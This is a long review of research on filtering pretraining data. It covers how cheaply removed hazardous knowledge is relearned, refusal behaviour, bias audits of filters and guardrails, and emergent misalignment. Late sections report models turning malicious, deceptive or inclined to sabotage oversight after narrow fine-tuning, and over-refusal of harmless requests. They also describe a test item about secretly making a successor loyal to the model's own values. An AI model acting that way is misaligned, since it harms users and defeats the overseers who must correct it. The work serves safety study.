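The gap between the filtered and unfiltered models keeps widening as the models improve if the filter is perfect, but levels off if the filter misses 10% of the examples, because the relative odds can't fall below 10%. This is a good argument for high recall, and so for accepting some loss of harmless text. The formula predicted the results well for chess and for a seven-billion-parameter model naming countries' capitals. It fitted several other skills only after Marosi and Antal adjusted it for each one.

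They then trained the models on the withheld examples. From the best checkpoint of each run, the chess models reached a set level of skill with at most 0.78% of the tokens that a new model needed, or 7.5% when some preparatory steps are counted. Learning a scrambled version of the rule, which was equally hard for a new model, took 2.4 to 16 times as many tokens as learning the real one. The models had evidently learned much of the real skill from the rest of the game. Models that were better at chess overall also relearned it faster.

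A low score before retraining is therefore weak evidence that the removed knowledge will be hard to relearn. At points where a ring should close, one model of molecular notation gave the correct symbol a probability of 0.0004, which rose to 0.36 after two training steps. Across 207 runs that began with scores near the minimum, the starting score correctly predicted which of two runs would need more retraining 53% of the time, barely better than chance. Rathi and Radford also found that RMU badly damaged medical prediction, yet its effect wore off fastest.

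How far this applies to weapons is uncertain. A model can work out much of the rule about check from games in which the king is safe, but it can't work out the result of a particular virology experiment from general biology. Most of the withheld examples also stayed where the model could read them. But Marosi and Antal report that a seven-billion-parameter model regained a programming language with little effort after they removed nearly all the documents about it.

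In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) independently repeated the medical experiment and tried to make relearning harder. After every 50 steps of pretraining on filtered text, they trained the model for one step to be worse at predicting medical documents. The table shows their largest models, with about one billion parameters. Losses are relative to an unfiltered model, and lower is better.

| Method | General text | Biology questions | Medical tokens needed to undo it |
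|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | −0.02 | +0.44 | 0.10 million |
| Document filtering, then RMU | +0.06 | +1.13 | 0.15 million |
| Token filtering | +0.06 | +1.01 | 0.23 million |
| Document filtering with suppression | +0.01 | +0.59 | 2.09 million |

Suppression made the filter 20 times harder to undo and only slightly increased the damage to the model's knowledge of biology. But when Glarou and Jaggi continued the attack to roughly 16 million tokens, the suppressed model did no worse on medical questions than the one with token filtering. Token filtering also had a much smaller advantage over document filtering here, about 2-fold compared with nearly 9-fold in Rathi and Radford's largest models.

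The 0.10 million tokens in the first row are about as many as in a novel, and far fewer than the 300 million in *Deep Ignorance*, by O'Brien and colleagues. Much of the difference probably arises because the two studies used different end points. Glarou and Jaggi stopped when the model predicted medical papers as well as an unfiltered one did, and a model can get partway there by learning how such papers are written. O'Brien and colleagues tested their model with questions about the content. An assessor who reports tamper resistance as a number of tokens should always state what the model could do at the end.

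Maiwald and colleagues, several of them at the UK's AI Security Institute, studied models that predict protein sequences. These models are usually open-weight and could help someone design a pathogen. The researchers removed viral proteins from the training data of models with up to three billion parameters. This worsened performance almost exclusively on viral proteins, and the effect was greater in larger models. Fine-tuning on the removed sequences reversed it for less than $80, even in the largest model.

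In Maiwald and colleagues' study, larger models needed a larger share of their pretraining tokens to recover, the reverse of what Rathi and Radford found. Rathi and Radford trained larger models on more data, whereas Maiwald and colleagues used the same amount for every model. Maiwald and colleagues also trained each model only once, so the trend they found needs confirmation.

Their comparison of narrow and broad filters may be more useful to a developer choosing a threshold. In a model with 650 million parameters, removing only the proteins of viruses that infect humans (0.11% of the data) raised the loss on viral proteins by 0.102. Removing all viral proteins and their close relatives (4.8%) raised it by 0.161. The broad filter deleted 42 times as much data but raised the loss only 1.6 times as much. Performance on non-viral proteins hardly changed with either filter, but for a language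 model, the broader filter would also delete harmless writing.

### Refusing a subject the model never learned

Users will still ask a filtered model about the missing subject, and it should decline to answer instead of making something up. Rathi and Radford trained their largest models to refuse consumer health questions and answer ordinary requests. If filtering out a subject made refusal harder to learn, as filtering out toxic text seems to make toxicity harder to suppress, the filtered models should have done badly.

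Refusal rates depended on the filtering method. After token removal, the model refused about twice as many of the health questions as the unfiltered model did, but it did not refuse notably more ordinary requests. After loss masking, it refused slightly fewer health questions. After document filtering, it refused ordinary requests almost as often as health questions, which would make it useless as an assistant.

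This raises a concern about *Deep Ignorance*, which filtered documents. O'Brien and colleagues did not give their models chat or refusal training, so they could not have seen the problem. A developer who copies their filter should test for it. The problem may not be general, because Rathi and Radford's result comes from models of one size and a single proxy subject, and circuit breaking combined well with the *Deep Ignorance* filter.

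Lee, Han and Yun (2026), in *Mark, Don't Erase*, found that knowing more about a dangerous subject can help a model refuse. They continued training finished models on biology papers, with a special marker before each hazardous sentence. They then taught the models to answer hazardous questions when the marker was present and to refuse the same questions when it was not. The company serving the model to the public never uses the marker.

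After ordinary refusal training, Lee and colleagues' main model, which has 14 billion parameters, refused 97 of 166 harmless questions about general virology, compared with 33 after the training with markers. They then varied the share of correct answers among the hazardous ones in the training data from 30% to 100%. Models with more hazardous knowledge were better at separating hazardous questions from harmless ones, although the correlation was moderate (0.54 over 24 runs). The method is only for closed models, because the hazardous knowledge stays in the weights.

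The two findings are compatible because the models had to make different distinctions. Rathi and Radford's models had to refuse questions about a whole field, while Lee and colleagues' models had to refuse some virology questions and answer the rest. Rathi and Radford's filtered models could distinguish medicine from other subjects nearly as well as the unfiltered one, but they struggled to distinguish neurology from infectious disease. Removing a subject is therefore reasonable if nobody needs the model's help with it. A company that wants its model to help vaccine researchers but refuse people posing as them may have to leave more of the knowledge in and rely on monitoring and closed weights.

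### Why facts and habits may respond differently

O'Brien and colleagues explain the contrast with toxicity by how precise the removed knowledge is and how few documents contain it. Few pages report how a given mutation affects a given virus, and a model that isn't trained on them can't easily work out the answer. But a model can learn contempt from novels, court reports and comment sections, and can form insults from ordinary words, so it can still learn most of this behavior after a filter deletes the worst pages.

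Rathi and Radford explain why refusal training still works. To refuse medical questions, a model only has to detect words unlike anything in its training data. This doesn't work for recognising toxicity, because nearly all the words also appear in innocent sentences in the training data. The difference would also explain why hiding medical tokens helped refusal more than masking them. It might explain why document filtering failed too, since filtering leaves medical passages scattered in other pages and so makes medical questions harder to distinguish from the training data, but this is a guess.

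Both explanations could be true, but so far neither has been tested directly. The toxicity and biology experiments used different models, corpora and attacks, so something other than the kind of content may explain the contrast. The claim about a small subset of documents also looks doubtful, or at least unnecessary. Glarou and Jaggi removed 20% of their corpus to filter out medicine, yet medical ability still fell sharply. Success may depend on whether a filter can find the relevant text, regardless of how much there is.

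Marosi and Antal's τ offers a way to measure the idea. If O'Brien and colleagues are right, τ should be small for hazardous biology and large for toxicity. With a τ of 3, for example, deleting every toxic example would still leave the model with 75% of its original odds of producing toxic text. A researcher could estimate both values by training one model on a full corpus, a second on the same corpus without the hazardous biology, and a third on the corpus without the toxic text.

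Such an experiment would be even more useful if it tested removing knowledge of cyber-attacks. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* lists as an open question whether filtering can limit harmful abilities that are closely tied to useful ones, as offensive hacking is to defensive security. A model that learns to program well has probably learned much of what an attacker needs. If so, the success of filtering in biology is a poor guide to how well it would work for cyber-attacks.

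### What developers disclose

Anthropic has published a filtering experiment of its own. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, compared six classifiers for text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, then trained pairs of models with and without the flagged documents. The selected filter lowered accuracy on hazardous multiple-choice questions from 33.7% to 30.8%. They describe this as a 33% reduction, because they measure from the 25% that guessing would give:

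1 − (30.8 − 25) / (33.7 − 25) ≈ 0.33

Scores in general knowledge, code and prose did not drop significantly. But the unfiltered model scored barely above chance on the hazardous-knowledge benchmark, so there was little knowledge to remove. On the biology part of this benchmark, always choosing the longest answer would have beaten both models. Chen and colleagues left for future work whether retraining could restore the removed knowledge, and they do not say whether any released Claude model was trained on data cleaned with the filter.

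A large model with written instructions was the best at sorting artificial test documents, but adding it as a second filtering stage on the real corpus slightly raised the trained model's score on hazardous knowledge. The researchers suspect that real web pages differ too much from the artificial ones. Filtering too aggressively mainly damaged the model's performance in ordinary chemistry and biology. A developer should therefore judge a classifier by the models it produces, and test neighbouring sciences separately.

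OpenAI has disclosed less about gpt-oss, its 2025 open-weight model. Fortune (2025) reported that the model card mentions filtering the pretraining data for harmful content, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge". Stella Biderman, one of O'Brien's co-authors, told Fortune that AI companies avoid giving details for competitive reasons and because of copyright risks. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* mentions a 2025 finding that one implementation of filtering was ineffective for gpt-oss, though gaps in model cards make such results hard to compare.

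Some developers do not yet filter hazardous knowledge out of their training data. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes removing duplicates, personal data and sexual or otherwise unsuitable content from the pretraining corpus, but leaves detection of individual harms for the future.

Makers of biological models tend to be more exact about what they remove. Maiwald and colleagues note that the training data for Evo 2, a genome model, leaves out viruses that infect eukaryotes (such as animals, plants and fungi), and that ESM3-open, a protein model, leaves out a large set of viral proteins. An auditor can work with rules this specific. To repeat the tests on a language model, an auditor would need the share of text removed, the filtering threshold, and an unfiltered model trained in the same way. Training a second full-size model costs so much that the comparison will usually have to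 use pairs of smaller models.

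## Checking whose writing the filters remove

A filter's precision is an average over all the text it examines, so the filter can look accurate even when most of its mistakes fall on pages by or about one group. The law may require some developers to check for this. An auditor samples text linked to several groups, runs the filter over it and compares the flag rates. People then read some of the flagged text and judge whether it should have been removed.

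The auditor has to decide early what links a text to a group. A page may mention the group, use its dialect, or come from a place where many of its members live. The choice matters because a hostile column about transgender people mentions them, but deleting it doesn't remove any transgender writer's work.

### The word list behind C4

The makers of C4, the corpus that supplied the clean text in the 4chan experiments, deleted every page containing a word from a list of banned words. The list was originally compiled to stop a search engine from suggesting obscene searches. Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, sorted 100,000 of the deleted pages into 50 clusters by vocabulary. Only 16 of the clusters, with 31% of the pages, were largely sexual. Others were about science, medicine, law or politics.

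The list removed pages mentioning sexual orientations more often than pages mentioning racial or ethnic groups. The researchers read a sample of 50 deleted pages and judged 22% of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" to be inoffensive or non-sexual. Most of these deletions therefore removed the kind of text the list was meant to remove.

The gap between dialects was much larger. Dodge and colleagues used a dialect model trained on 60 million tweets to estimate that the list removed 42% of pages in African American English and 32% in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% in White-aligned English. The list includes a reclaimed slur that is less offensive when a Black speaker uses it, which probably explains part of the gap.

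African American English made up 0.07% of the pages that remained in C4. Based on the removal rates, its share would have been about 0.11% without the word list, so most of the scarcity has other causes. One possible cause is the dialect model, which was trained on tweets and may not detect the dialect on web pages.

### Working out a rate ratio

Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, ran the same word list and six other filters on samples from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They searched the text for people's names and looked up each person's gender and origin in Wikidata, a public database. In the average sample, the word list flagged 4.2% of the mentions of Western women (about 932 of 22,185) and 2.3% of the mentions of Western men (about 1,961 of 85,276).

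The rate ratio is 4.2 / 2.3 ≈ 1.83. Its uncertainty is easiest to calculate on a logarithmic scale, where the standard error is

√(1/932 − 1/22,185 + 1/1,961 − 1/85,276) ≈ 0.039

and the 95% confidence interval is

1.83 × e^(±1.96 × 0.039), or about 1.69 to 1.97.

If the interval excludes 1, chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap. But the formula treats every mention as independent, and a page about one actress may name her ten times, so the true interval is wider. An auditor can allow for this by repeatedly resampling whole pages or websites and recalculating the ratio each time.

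When a filter flags few texts, an auditor needs a large sample to compare its flag rates between groups. If it flags 1% of one group's texts and 1.5% of another's, the auditor needs about 4,000 independent texts from each group before the 95% confidence interval around the measured ratio of 1.5 excludes 1.

A ratio can also make a small loss look large. One classifier flagged 0.89% of the mentions of Western women and 0.21% of those of Western men. The rate for women was more than four times as high, but the difference was only about 7 mentions in 1,000. A quality filter modelled on pages linked from Reddit removed 44.6% of the mentions of Western men and 33.1% of those of Western women, a difference of 115 in 1,000 in the opposite direction. A developer should report the difference as well as the ratio, and test the filters in the order they will run. Few developers seem to do any of this.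 A notable exception in the 55 technical reports that Stranisci and Hardmeier surveyed was Dolma, an open corpus whose developers tested their toxicity classifier on several English dialects.

### Four filters and three guardrails

In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) applied a similar method to 308,308 Common Crawl sentences. They tested four pretraining filters and three guardrails, models that screen a chatbot's inputs and outputs while people use it. The table gives the percentage of sentences each system flagged, by the group mentioned. It leaves out one filter, HateBERT, which flagged almost nothing.

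| System | Cisgender | Transgender | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shutterstock (the C4 word list) | 48.5 | 76.8 | 47.3 | 61.4 |
| Hatebase (slur list) | 5.7 | 3.5 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Dolma (toxicity classifier) | 23.0 | 20.5 | 23.5 | 25.5 |
| Llama-Guard (guardrail) | 21.5 | 38.1 | 19.4 | 30.1 |
| MD-Judge (guardrail) | 33.0 | 48.1 | 31.3 | 43.3 |
| Qwen3Guard (guardrail) | 43.6 | 68.3 | 42.1 | 56.5 |

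Meta's Llama-Guard flagged mentions of transgender people 1.8 times as often as mentions of cisgender people, and mentions of women 1.6 times as often as mentions of men. The paper concludes that all the systems over-flag marginalised groups, but its figures support this only for the C4 word list and the guardrails. The slur list flagged transgender mentions less often than cisgender ones, because it has few words aimed at transgender people.

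The regional results are more extreme. The C4 word list flagged 99.3% of the sentences mentioning Central America, and Llama-Guard flagged 95.9% of them, compared with 26.2% for other regions. The Dolma classifier flagged only 8.1%. Rates so close to 100% may come from a few websites that repeat the same sexual advertisement. The paper's confidence intervals would not reflect this repetition, because they are calculated as if each sentence were independent.

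These percentages don't measure how much ordinary web text a system would remove. The C4 word list flagged 47.3% of the mentions of men here, but only 2.3% of the mentions of Western men in the earlier audit. According to the paper, the group rates come from 72,659 sentences that at least one of the four filters had already flagged. If so, the four filters' rates for any group should add up to at least 100%. For cisgender mentions they add up to 77.3%, so the stated method and the printed rates can't both be right.

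Choosing sentences this way can also create a gap where none exists. Suppose a word list flags 200 of 10,000 sentences about each of two groups, a rate of 2% for both. A classifier flags 200 other sentences about the first group but only 50 others about the second. Among the sentences flagged by either system, the word list flagged 50% (200/400) of those about the first group and 80% (200/250) of those about the second. A new audit should draw its sample before any filter runs.

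Even with a proper sample, a high ratio would not prove over-flagging, which means flagging harmless text. Many of the flagged sentences may be pornographic. Pornographic sites often mention women and transgender people, and the guardrails agreed much more with the C4 list, which consists of sexual words, than with the other filters. Somebody has to read the flagged sentences to find out how many are harmless.

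### Asking what is lost either way

Stranisci and colleagues had two linguistics students read 500 of the sentences. For each one, they said whether they would remove it and what harm could come from keeping it and from removing it. They would have kept 88.5% of the text the filters flagged and 91.3% of the text the guardrails flagged.

Their most common reason for keeping a sentence, given for 76, was that it contained practical information. One of these, which the Dolma classifier had flagged, described how doctors examine a wart. They wanted to keep another 54 because of the political viewpoint the sentences expressed. Their most common reason for removing a sentence, given for 41, was that it treated sex workers as goods. But they wanted to keep 22 others, including an advertisement for call girls in Hyderabad, because deleting them would make sex workers less visible. Asking about the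 harms of both keeping and removing a sentence reveals these conflicts, which a single question about toxicity would hide.

The 88.5% figure is not an estimate for all filtered text, because the researchers deliberately included many sentences on which the systems disagreed. An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose readers would keep 95% of the disputed sentences but only 50% of the undisputed ones. If 80% of the sample is disputed, they keep 86% of it. If only 40% of all flagged text is disputed, the right figure is

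0.4 × 95% + 0.6 × 50% = 68%.

An auditor who oversamples disagreements should weight the answers like this before reporting a total.

The students gave the same answer 85% of the time, but chance alone would have made them agree about 72% of the time, because both usually chose to keep the sentence. (The 72% is derived from their Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, which was 0.46.) Two students from one discipline also can't represent the groups concerned.

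The guardrail results need even more caution. Developers build guardrails to judge conversations, but Stranisci and colleagues gave them isolated web sentences as if a user had typed them. They also counted Qwen3Guard's "controversial" verdicts as unsafe in the main analysis. The study is good evidence that these systems flag a lot of text that some readers would keep, but it doesn't establish how much, or whether the harmless text they flag comes mainly from particular groups. To find out, an auditor would need readers from the groups concerned to judge a random sample of each group's text, and would then calculate the ratio using only the text those readers found harmless.

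### From missing text to a biased model

Filtering out a group's text matters most if the model then works worse for that group or depicts it less fairly. For dialects, the closest evidence comes from detoxification methods applied after pretraining. Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) tested four of these on GPT-2, an early language model, in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*. One method, which steers the output with a toxicity classifier, raised perplexity 2.1-fold on harmless tweets in White-aligned English and 4.3-fold on harmless tweets mentioning minority identities.

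Stronger detoxification did more damage. The original model's perplexity was about three times as high on African American English as on White-aligned English. At the strongest setting of another detoxification method, it was almost 400 times as high. Crowdworkers who compared the models' continuations found that the detoxified models strayed from the topic more when the prompt was in African American English.

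Xu and colleagues blame the labelled comments that all four methods relied on. Crowdworkers who don't know African American English often mistake it for abuse, and many abusive comments mention the minority they target. A classifier trained on such labels learns to treat the dialect and the names of minorities as signs of toxicity. A pretraining filter trained on the same labels could learn the same mistake, but Xu and colleagues didn't test one, so they couldn't observe what happens when a model never sees the removed text.

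The evidence for images is more direct. OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* (2022) describes training two versions of an image generator, one of them on data from which classifiers had removed violent and sexual images. For the prompt "a ceo", the unfiltered model produced mostly images of men, and the filtered model produced almost only images of men. Filtering had reduced the frequency of the word "woman" in the captions by 14% and of "man" by 6%. OpenAI suspected that the original data showed women in sexual contexts more often than men, and that the classifiers might also be biased.

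OpenAI repaired much of this without putting the pictures back. It trained another classifier to guess whether an image came from the unfiltered or the filtered collection, then gave each remaining image the weight

P(unfiltered | image) / P(filtered | image)

An image with an 80% probability of coming from the unfiltered collection gets a weight of 0.8/0.2 = 4, as though it appeared four times. Images similar to those the filter removed therefore count for more in training. OpenAI deliberately used a weak classifier so that it would pick up broad categories such as women and not reconstruct the filter's rule. With reweighting, the frequencies of "woman" and "man" changed by only about 1%, and the biased examples looked much more like the unfiltered model's output.

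However, reweighting works only on the data that the filter kept. If a text filter deletes every page in which women describe harassment, reweighting cannot restore their accounts. The filters for DALL·E 2 removed about 5% of the data, most of it harmless. According to the *DALL·E 3 System Card*, OpenAI then loosened its broad filters and added narrower ones for graphic sexual and hateful images, which gave it more training data and reduced the model's bias against generating images of women.

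### Hazard filters and writing about disease

All of these audits concern filters for toxicity, quality or language. Nobody appears to have published an audit of a hazard filter by region, language or group. Whether hazard filters over-flag some regions is therefore untested, but there are reasons to suspect they do.

Health workers, journalists and charities writing about places where infectious disease is common can hardly avoid terms on the *Deep Ignorance* word list, such as "pathogen". O'Brien and colleagues report that the scientific papers their filter removed were often about public health and that text about COVID-19 was a common false positive. They did not measure the filter's accuracy on the real corpus or break down the removed text by region.

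Rathi and Radford print a few labelled documents, including a report that leishmaniasis, a disease spread by sand flies, is increasing in Syria because the war has disrupted waste and hygiene management. Their filter correctly marked the medical parts, since it targeted medicine. A filter aimed at weapons should keep the report, because nothing in it would help anyone make a weapon. If that filter deletes whole documents and removes this one by mistake, the model loses information about the war as well as the disease.

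Another example is an article about growing vegetables without soil, which mentions pathogens, E. coli and salmonella in a single sentence. The *Deep Ignorance* list flags a page with two listed terms, so whether this article stays in the training data may depend on whether "salmonella" is also on the list.

A test for regional bias could borrow its method from *AboutMe* (Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024), which used the self-descriptions on 10.3 million websites to infer who made them and where. It assigned each site to the country that its "about" page mentioned most, which was right about 91% of the time. One tool for detecting English removed pages from Eastern Asia 2.4 times as often as pages from Northern Europe, partly because many of the Eastern Asian pages also contained text in another language. When the study controlled for topic, Asian pages still had the lowest English scores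 of any continent.

An audit of a hazard filter would need to control for topic. In the invented example below, an auditor has sampled harmless pages from two regions and separated the ones about disease.

| | Region A | Region B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless pages | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Pages about disease | 800 | 200 |
| Disease pages flagged | 240 (30%) | 40 (20%) |
| Other pages flagged | 46 (0.5%) | 49 (0.5%) |
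| All pages flagged | 286 (2.9%) | 89 (0.9%) |

The overall ratio is 3.2 (95% confidence interval about 2.5 to 4.1). If the filter flagged Region A's disease pages at Region B's rate of 20%, it would flag 206 of Region A's pages and the ratio would fall to 2.3. Most of the gap therefore arises because more of Region A's pages are about disease, and a classifier that treated both regions' disease pages alike would close less than half of it. Closing the rest would require a filter that flags fewer harmless disease pages from every region.

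Filters need a separate test across languages. O'Brien and colleagues trained their classifier only on English, so in other languages it might flag harmless text or let hazardous text through. The second mistake would be a frontier risk. A developer who adds text in more languages to reduce bias could also be adding hazardous material that the filter can't recognise. An auditor could translate documents with known labels into several languages and count both kinds of mistake in each. Translations tend to be tidier than ordinary web pages, so the auditor should also use some text that native speakers wrote.

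The keep-or-remove questions suit hazard filters well, but linguistics students could not answer them. Each flagged page would need one reader who can judge how useful it would be to a weapon maker and another who knows public health in the region concerned. The auditor should publish the counts but not the pages, because a list of correctly flagged documents would help attackers find dangerous material.

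Outsiders could begin without any developer's help, because O'Brien and colleagues released their filtering code, training data and models. Besides counting flagged documents, they could ask the filtered and unfiltered models harmless questions about diseases in different regions. If the filtered model did worse than the unfiltered one on leishmaniasis in Syria but no worse on Lyme disease in Germany, the filter would have harmed people it was never aimed at. These models are weak, so finding no difference would be less informative.

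If the audit found a gap, the DALL·E 2 repair would need changing before use here. It gives the most weight to whatever most resembles the removed material, which with a hazard filter could be the biology closest to weapons. Weighting pages by region or language, regardless of subject, would largely avoid this. A developer who replaces removed documents, as O'Brien and colleagues did, could also draw more replacements from the regions that lost the most. Neither repair requires a weaker filter. The two aims would conflict only over harmless pages that the classifier can't tell from hazardous ones, because keeping those means letting some hazardous pages through.

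## Testing whether toxicity, bias and misaligned behaviour change together

Filtering training data for one kind of content can also change a model in ways that tests for that content don't measure. OpenAI's filter for violent and sexual images also left DALL·E 2 showing almost only men as chief executives, which a test for violent images would not have revealed. A developer who changes a model for one goal therefore has to rerun the tests for the others.

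### What to test

The table gives a minimal set of tests, with one way in which a good score on each can mislead.

| Test | What the assessor does | Why a good score can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | Samples continuations of ordinary and provocative prompts and scores them for abuse | The model may have become incoherent |
| Stereotypes | Asks whether the model agrees with stereotyped statements and with their opposites | The model may disagree with everything |
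| Unequal treatment in decisions | Submits the same job application or medical history under different names and in different dialects | An average may hide a gap for one group |
| Refusal of harmless requests | Asks harmless questions that resemble harmful ones | The model may answer the harmful ones too |
| Hazardous knowledge | Asks proxy questions before and after fine-tuning | The model may have lost ordinary biology as well |
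| Deceptive or power-seeking behaviour | Describes situations in which lying or avoiding oversight would help the model reach a goal | Short questions may not predict behaviour in long tasks |

The assessor should also test general ability and compliance with harmful requests, because a model can improve on several of these measures just by becoming less useful.

Stereotypes and decisions need separate tests because a model can reject a prejudiced statement and still act on the prejudice. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026), a study of what safety training costs speakers of different languages, notes that as alignment has spread, bias has shifted from openly biased text towards worse service and covert discrimination. It also cites evidence that safety mechanisms treat demographic groups differently, so refusal rates need a breakdown by group. Refusals can rise for everyone, too. *Vulnerability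 Mitigation for Safety-Aligned Language Models via Debiasing* (2025) reports that a safety-trained model sometimes refused harmless prompts, especially after stronger safety training. (The "bias" in that title is a general lean towards refusal, not prejudice.)

HELM Safety, a public test suite, covers part of this set. It includes tests of social bias, harassment, self-harm and the balance between helpfulness and harmlessness, according to Stanford HAI's yearly survey of the field, the *AI Index Report 2026*. Most models released in 2024 and 2025 have mean scores between 0.90 and 0.98, which leaves little room to detect a side effect. The mean can also stay the same if bias gets worse while something else improves, so an assessor should report each score separately.

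### Emergent misalignment and the "toxic persona"

In 2025, Betley and colleagues found that training a model to do one bad thing can make it do many others. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on answers that contained insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, an effect known as emergent misalignment.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) repeated and extended this work at OpenAI in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. They generated 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, and fine-tuned GPT-4o on correct, subtly wrong or obviously wrong answers. They gave the models 44 unrelated prompts and counted answers that showed malicious intent or promoted illegal or unethical acts. Training on wrong answers from any one of the fields made the model misaligned, while training on correct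 answers did not. When asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

To find the cause, the researchers compared GPT-4o's activations before and after fine-tuning, using a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features. They picked 1,000 features that had become more active, steered the original model along each of them, and kept the ten that affected misalignment most. The feature with the strongest effect was most active on web text in which morally questionable characters speak abusively, so they named it the "toxic persona". Steering GPT-4o towards this feature made it malicious, and steering the misaligned models away from it suppressed their misalignment.

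Wang and colleagues suggest that a model learns to imitate many characters during pretraining, some of them nasty. Fine-tuning on bad advice makes the model more likely to imitate the sort of character who would give it. Such a character also does other bad things, so the model can start doing them without being fine-tuned on each one.

This is good evidence that abusive speech and wider misbehaviour share a cause inside the model, but several features are involved. Steering towards the toxic persona produced more illegal recommendations but did not increase factual errors, whereas steering towards a sarcasm feature did. The study provides little evidence about bias, because none of the eight prompt categories in its main test concerned stereotypes or unequal treatment.

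A narrow test can easily miss a change. Wang and colleagues trained a model to cheat on programming problems, and it scored 0% on their main misalignment test even though it had become more deceptive and more inclined to sabotage oversight. A refusal test could also miss emergent misalignment, since *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) notes that affected models can still refuse direct harmful requests. The choice of questions matters too, because *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found that the effect was uneven across test questions. It also found that a model's activations before fine-tuning could help predict where the effect would appear.

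A developer with access to the activations may get an earlier warning of misalignment. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, the toxic persona became more active when only 5% of the fine-tuning data was bad. Misalignment appeared on the main test only at higher shares, about 25% for health advice and 75% for code. At least this kind of misalignment took little data to reverse. Training on 120 examples of secure code almost eliminated it in the model that had learned from insecure code, although some related misbehaviour didn't fully return to its original level.

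### Would removing toxic text prevent it?

If models learn the toxic persona from web text, removing that text might prevent emergent misalignment. Nobody appears to have published a test of whether filtering toxic text out of pretraining data lowers misalignment. The closest work traces the features back to the kind of text they may come from.

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, studied four open-weight models with 7 to 27 billion parameters. They found that steering the models towards certain individual features caused misalignment, then searched a million web documents for those that activated these features most. Many of these documents were about villains, domination and manipulation. They came mainly from blogs, opinion posts on political or moral subjects, and fan pages about fictional characters, and some were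 first-person accounts of abuse.

A filter for slurs would let much of this through. A filter broad enough to catch it would also delete fiction, political argument and the testimony of people who had suffered abuse. Even if the broader filter reduced misalignment, it could silence some of the people whom efforts to reduce bias are meant to protect.

Vetter and colleagues also fine-tuned models on up to 1,000 of these documents, after a language model had cleaned them up and written a matching prompt for each. At most 4.6% of the answers were misaligned, and in that case another 32% were incoherent. When a language model instead wrote new questions and answers inspired by the documents, one model fine-tuned on them gave misaligned answers 10.4% of the time, with fewer than 10% incoherent. The same model gave misaligned answers 4.0% of the time when the questions and answers were inspired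 by random web pages, so the subject of the documents mattered, but so did the form or machine-written style of the training data.

These results don't settle whether a pretraining filter would work. Fine-tuning a finished model on 1,000 documents is very different from leaving such documents out of a corpus of billions, which the researchers could not afford to try. They also had to search a public corpus, because the developers of the four models have not released their training data.

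The evidence for filtering post-training data is better. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) fine-tuned four models on ordinary conversations after removing examples that a forecasting system had linked to misalignment. On a multiple-choice test, this added less misalignment than using all the conversations or deleting half of them at random. The comparison with random deletion shows that having less data doesn't alone explain the improvement. A standard classifier did equally well on one of the four models. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) also cites work in which filtering "production" datasets reduced misalignment after post-training.

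Correcting bad examples may work better than deleting them, as rewriting did for toxic web pages. *Correct, Don't Delete* (2026) reports that, in preference training data, swapping the better and worse labels on the most harmful pairs reduced a bad behaviour more than removing the pairs did, but only at the largest of the three scales tested. None of this work removed toxic text from pretraining data, so it can't show that a toxicity filter would make a model less deceptive.

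### What models read about AI

The most relevant pretraining experiment varied the amount of text about AI in the training data. *Alignment Pretraining* tested the hypothesis that a model trained on many stories about treacherous AI systems might behave like them. The experiment used four versions of a 6.9-billion-parameter model, each trained on 500 billion tokens of web text and then 50 billion tokens of mostly longer or higher-quality text.

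The researchers trained one version on unfiltered text and a second on text filtered with a word list to remove most discussion of AI. For the other two, they kept the unfiltered text and added synthetic documents equal to about 1% of the training data. These documents showed AI systems in high-stakes situations, behaving badly in one version's documents and well in the other's.

The test had 4,174 questions, each offering a choice between a good and a bad action. In one, the model is designing its successor and can either make it follow the developers' goals or secretly make it loyal to the model's own values. The researchers wrote synthetic documents about the situations in the 2,671 questions based on articles, but not for the 1,503 based on textbooks. The table shows how often the models chose the bad action before post-training.

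| Training data | Article questions | Textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Guessing would give 50%, so the unfiltered model may have been choosing almost at random. The documents about well-behaved AI had by far the largest effect, and the textbook results show that this effect extended beyond the situations the documents described. All four models then went through the same post-training. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the unfiltered model still chose the bad action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained with the documents about well-behaved AI.

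Good examples also helped when they were added only in an extra stage that made up the last 1% of training. The misalignment rate after post-training was then 15.2%, compared with 13.2% when the examples were present throughout. A developer could therefore try the method on an existing base model without paying to train a new one.

The model trained on extra stories about badly behaved AI was less misaligned after post-training than the unfiltered model. The researchers compare this with the 4chan experiment, in which training on some toxic data made toxicity easier to suppress later. This result is another reason not to assume that removing bad examples from pretraining data makes the finished model safer.

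The evidence has several limits. The researchers trained each version only once and tested it by having it choose between two written options, which is much easier than behaving well during a long task. The models were small and English-only. Alignment pretraining also failed to protect them from emergent misalignment, so a model that has learned how a good AI behaves can still become misaligned through later training.

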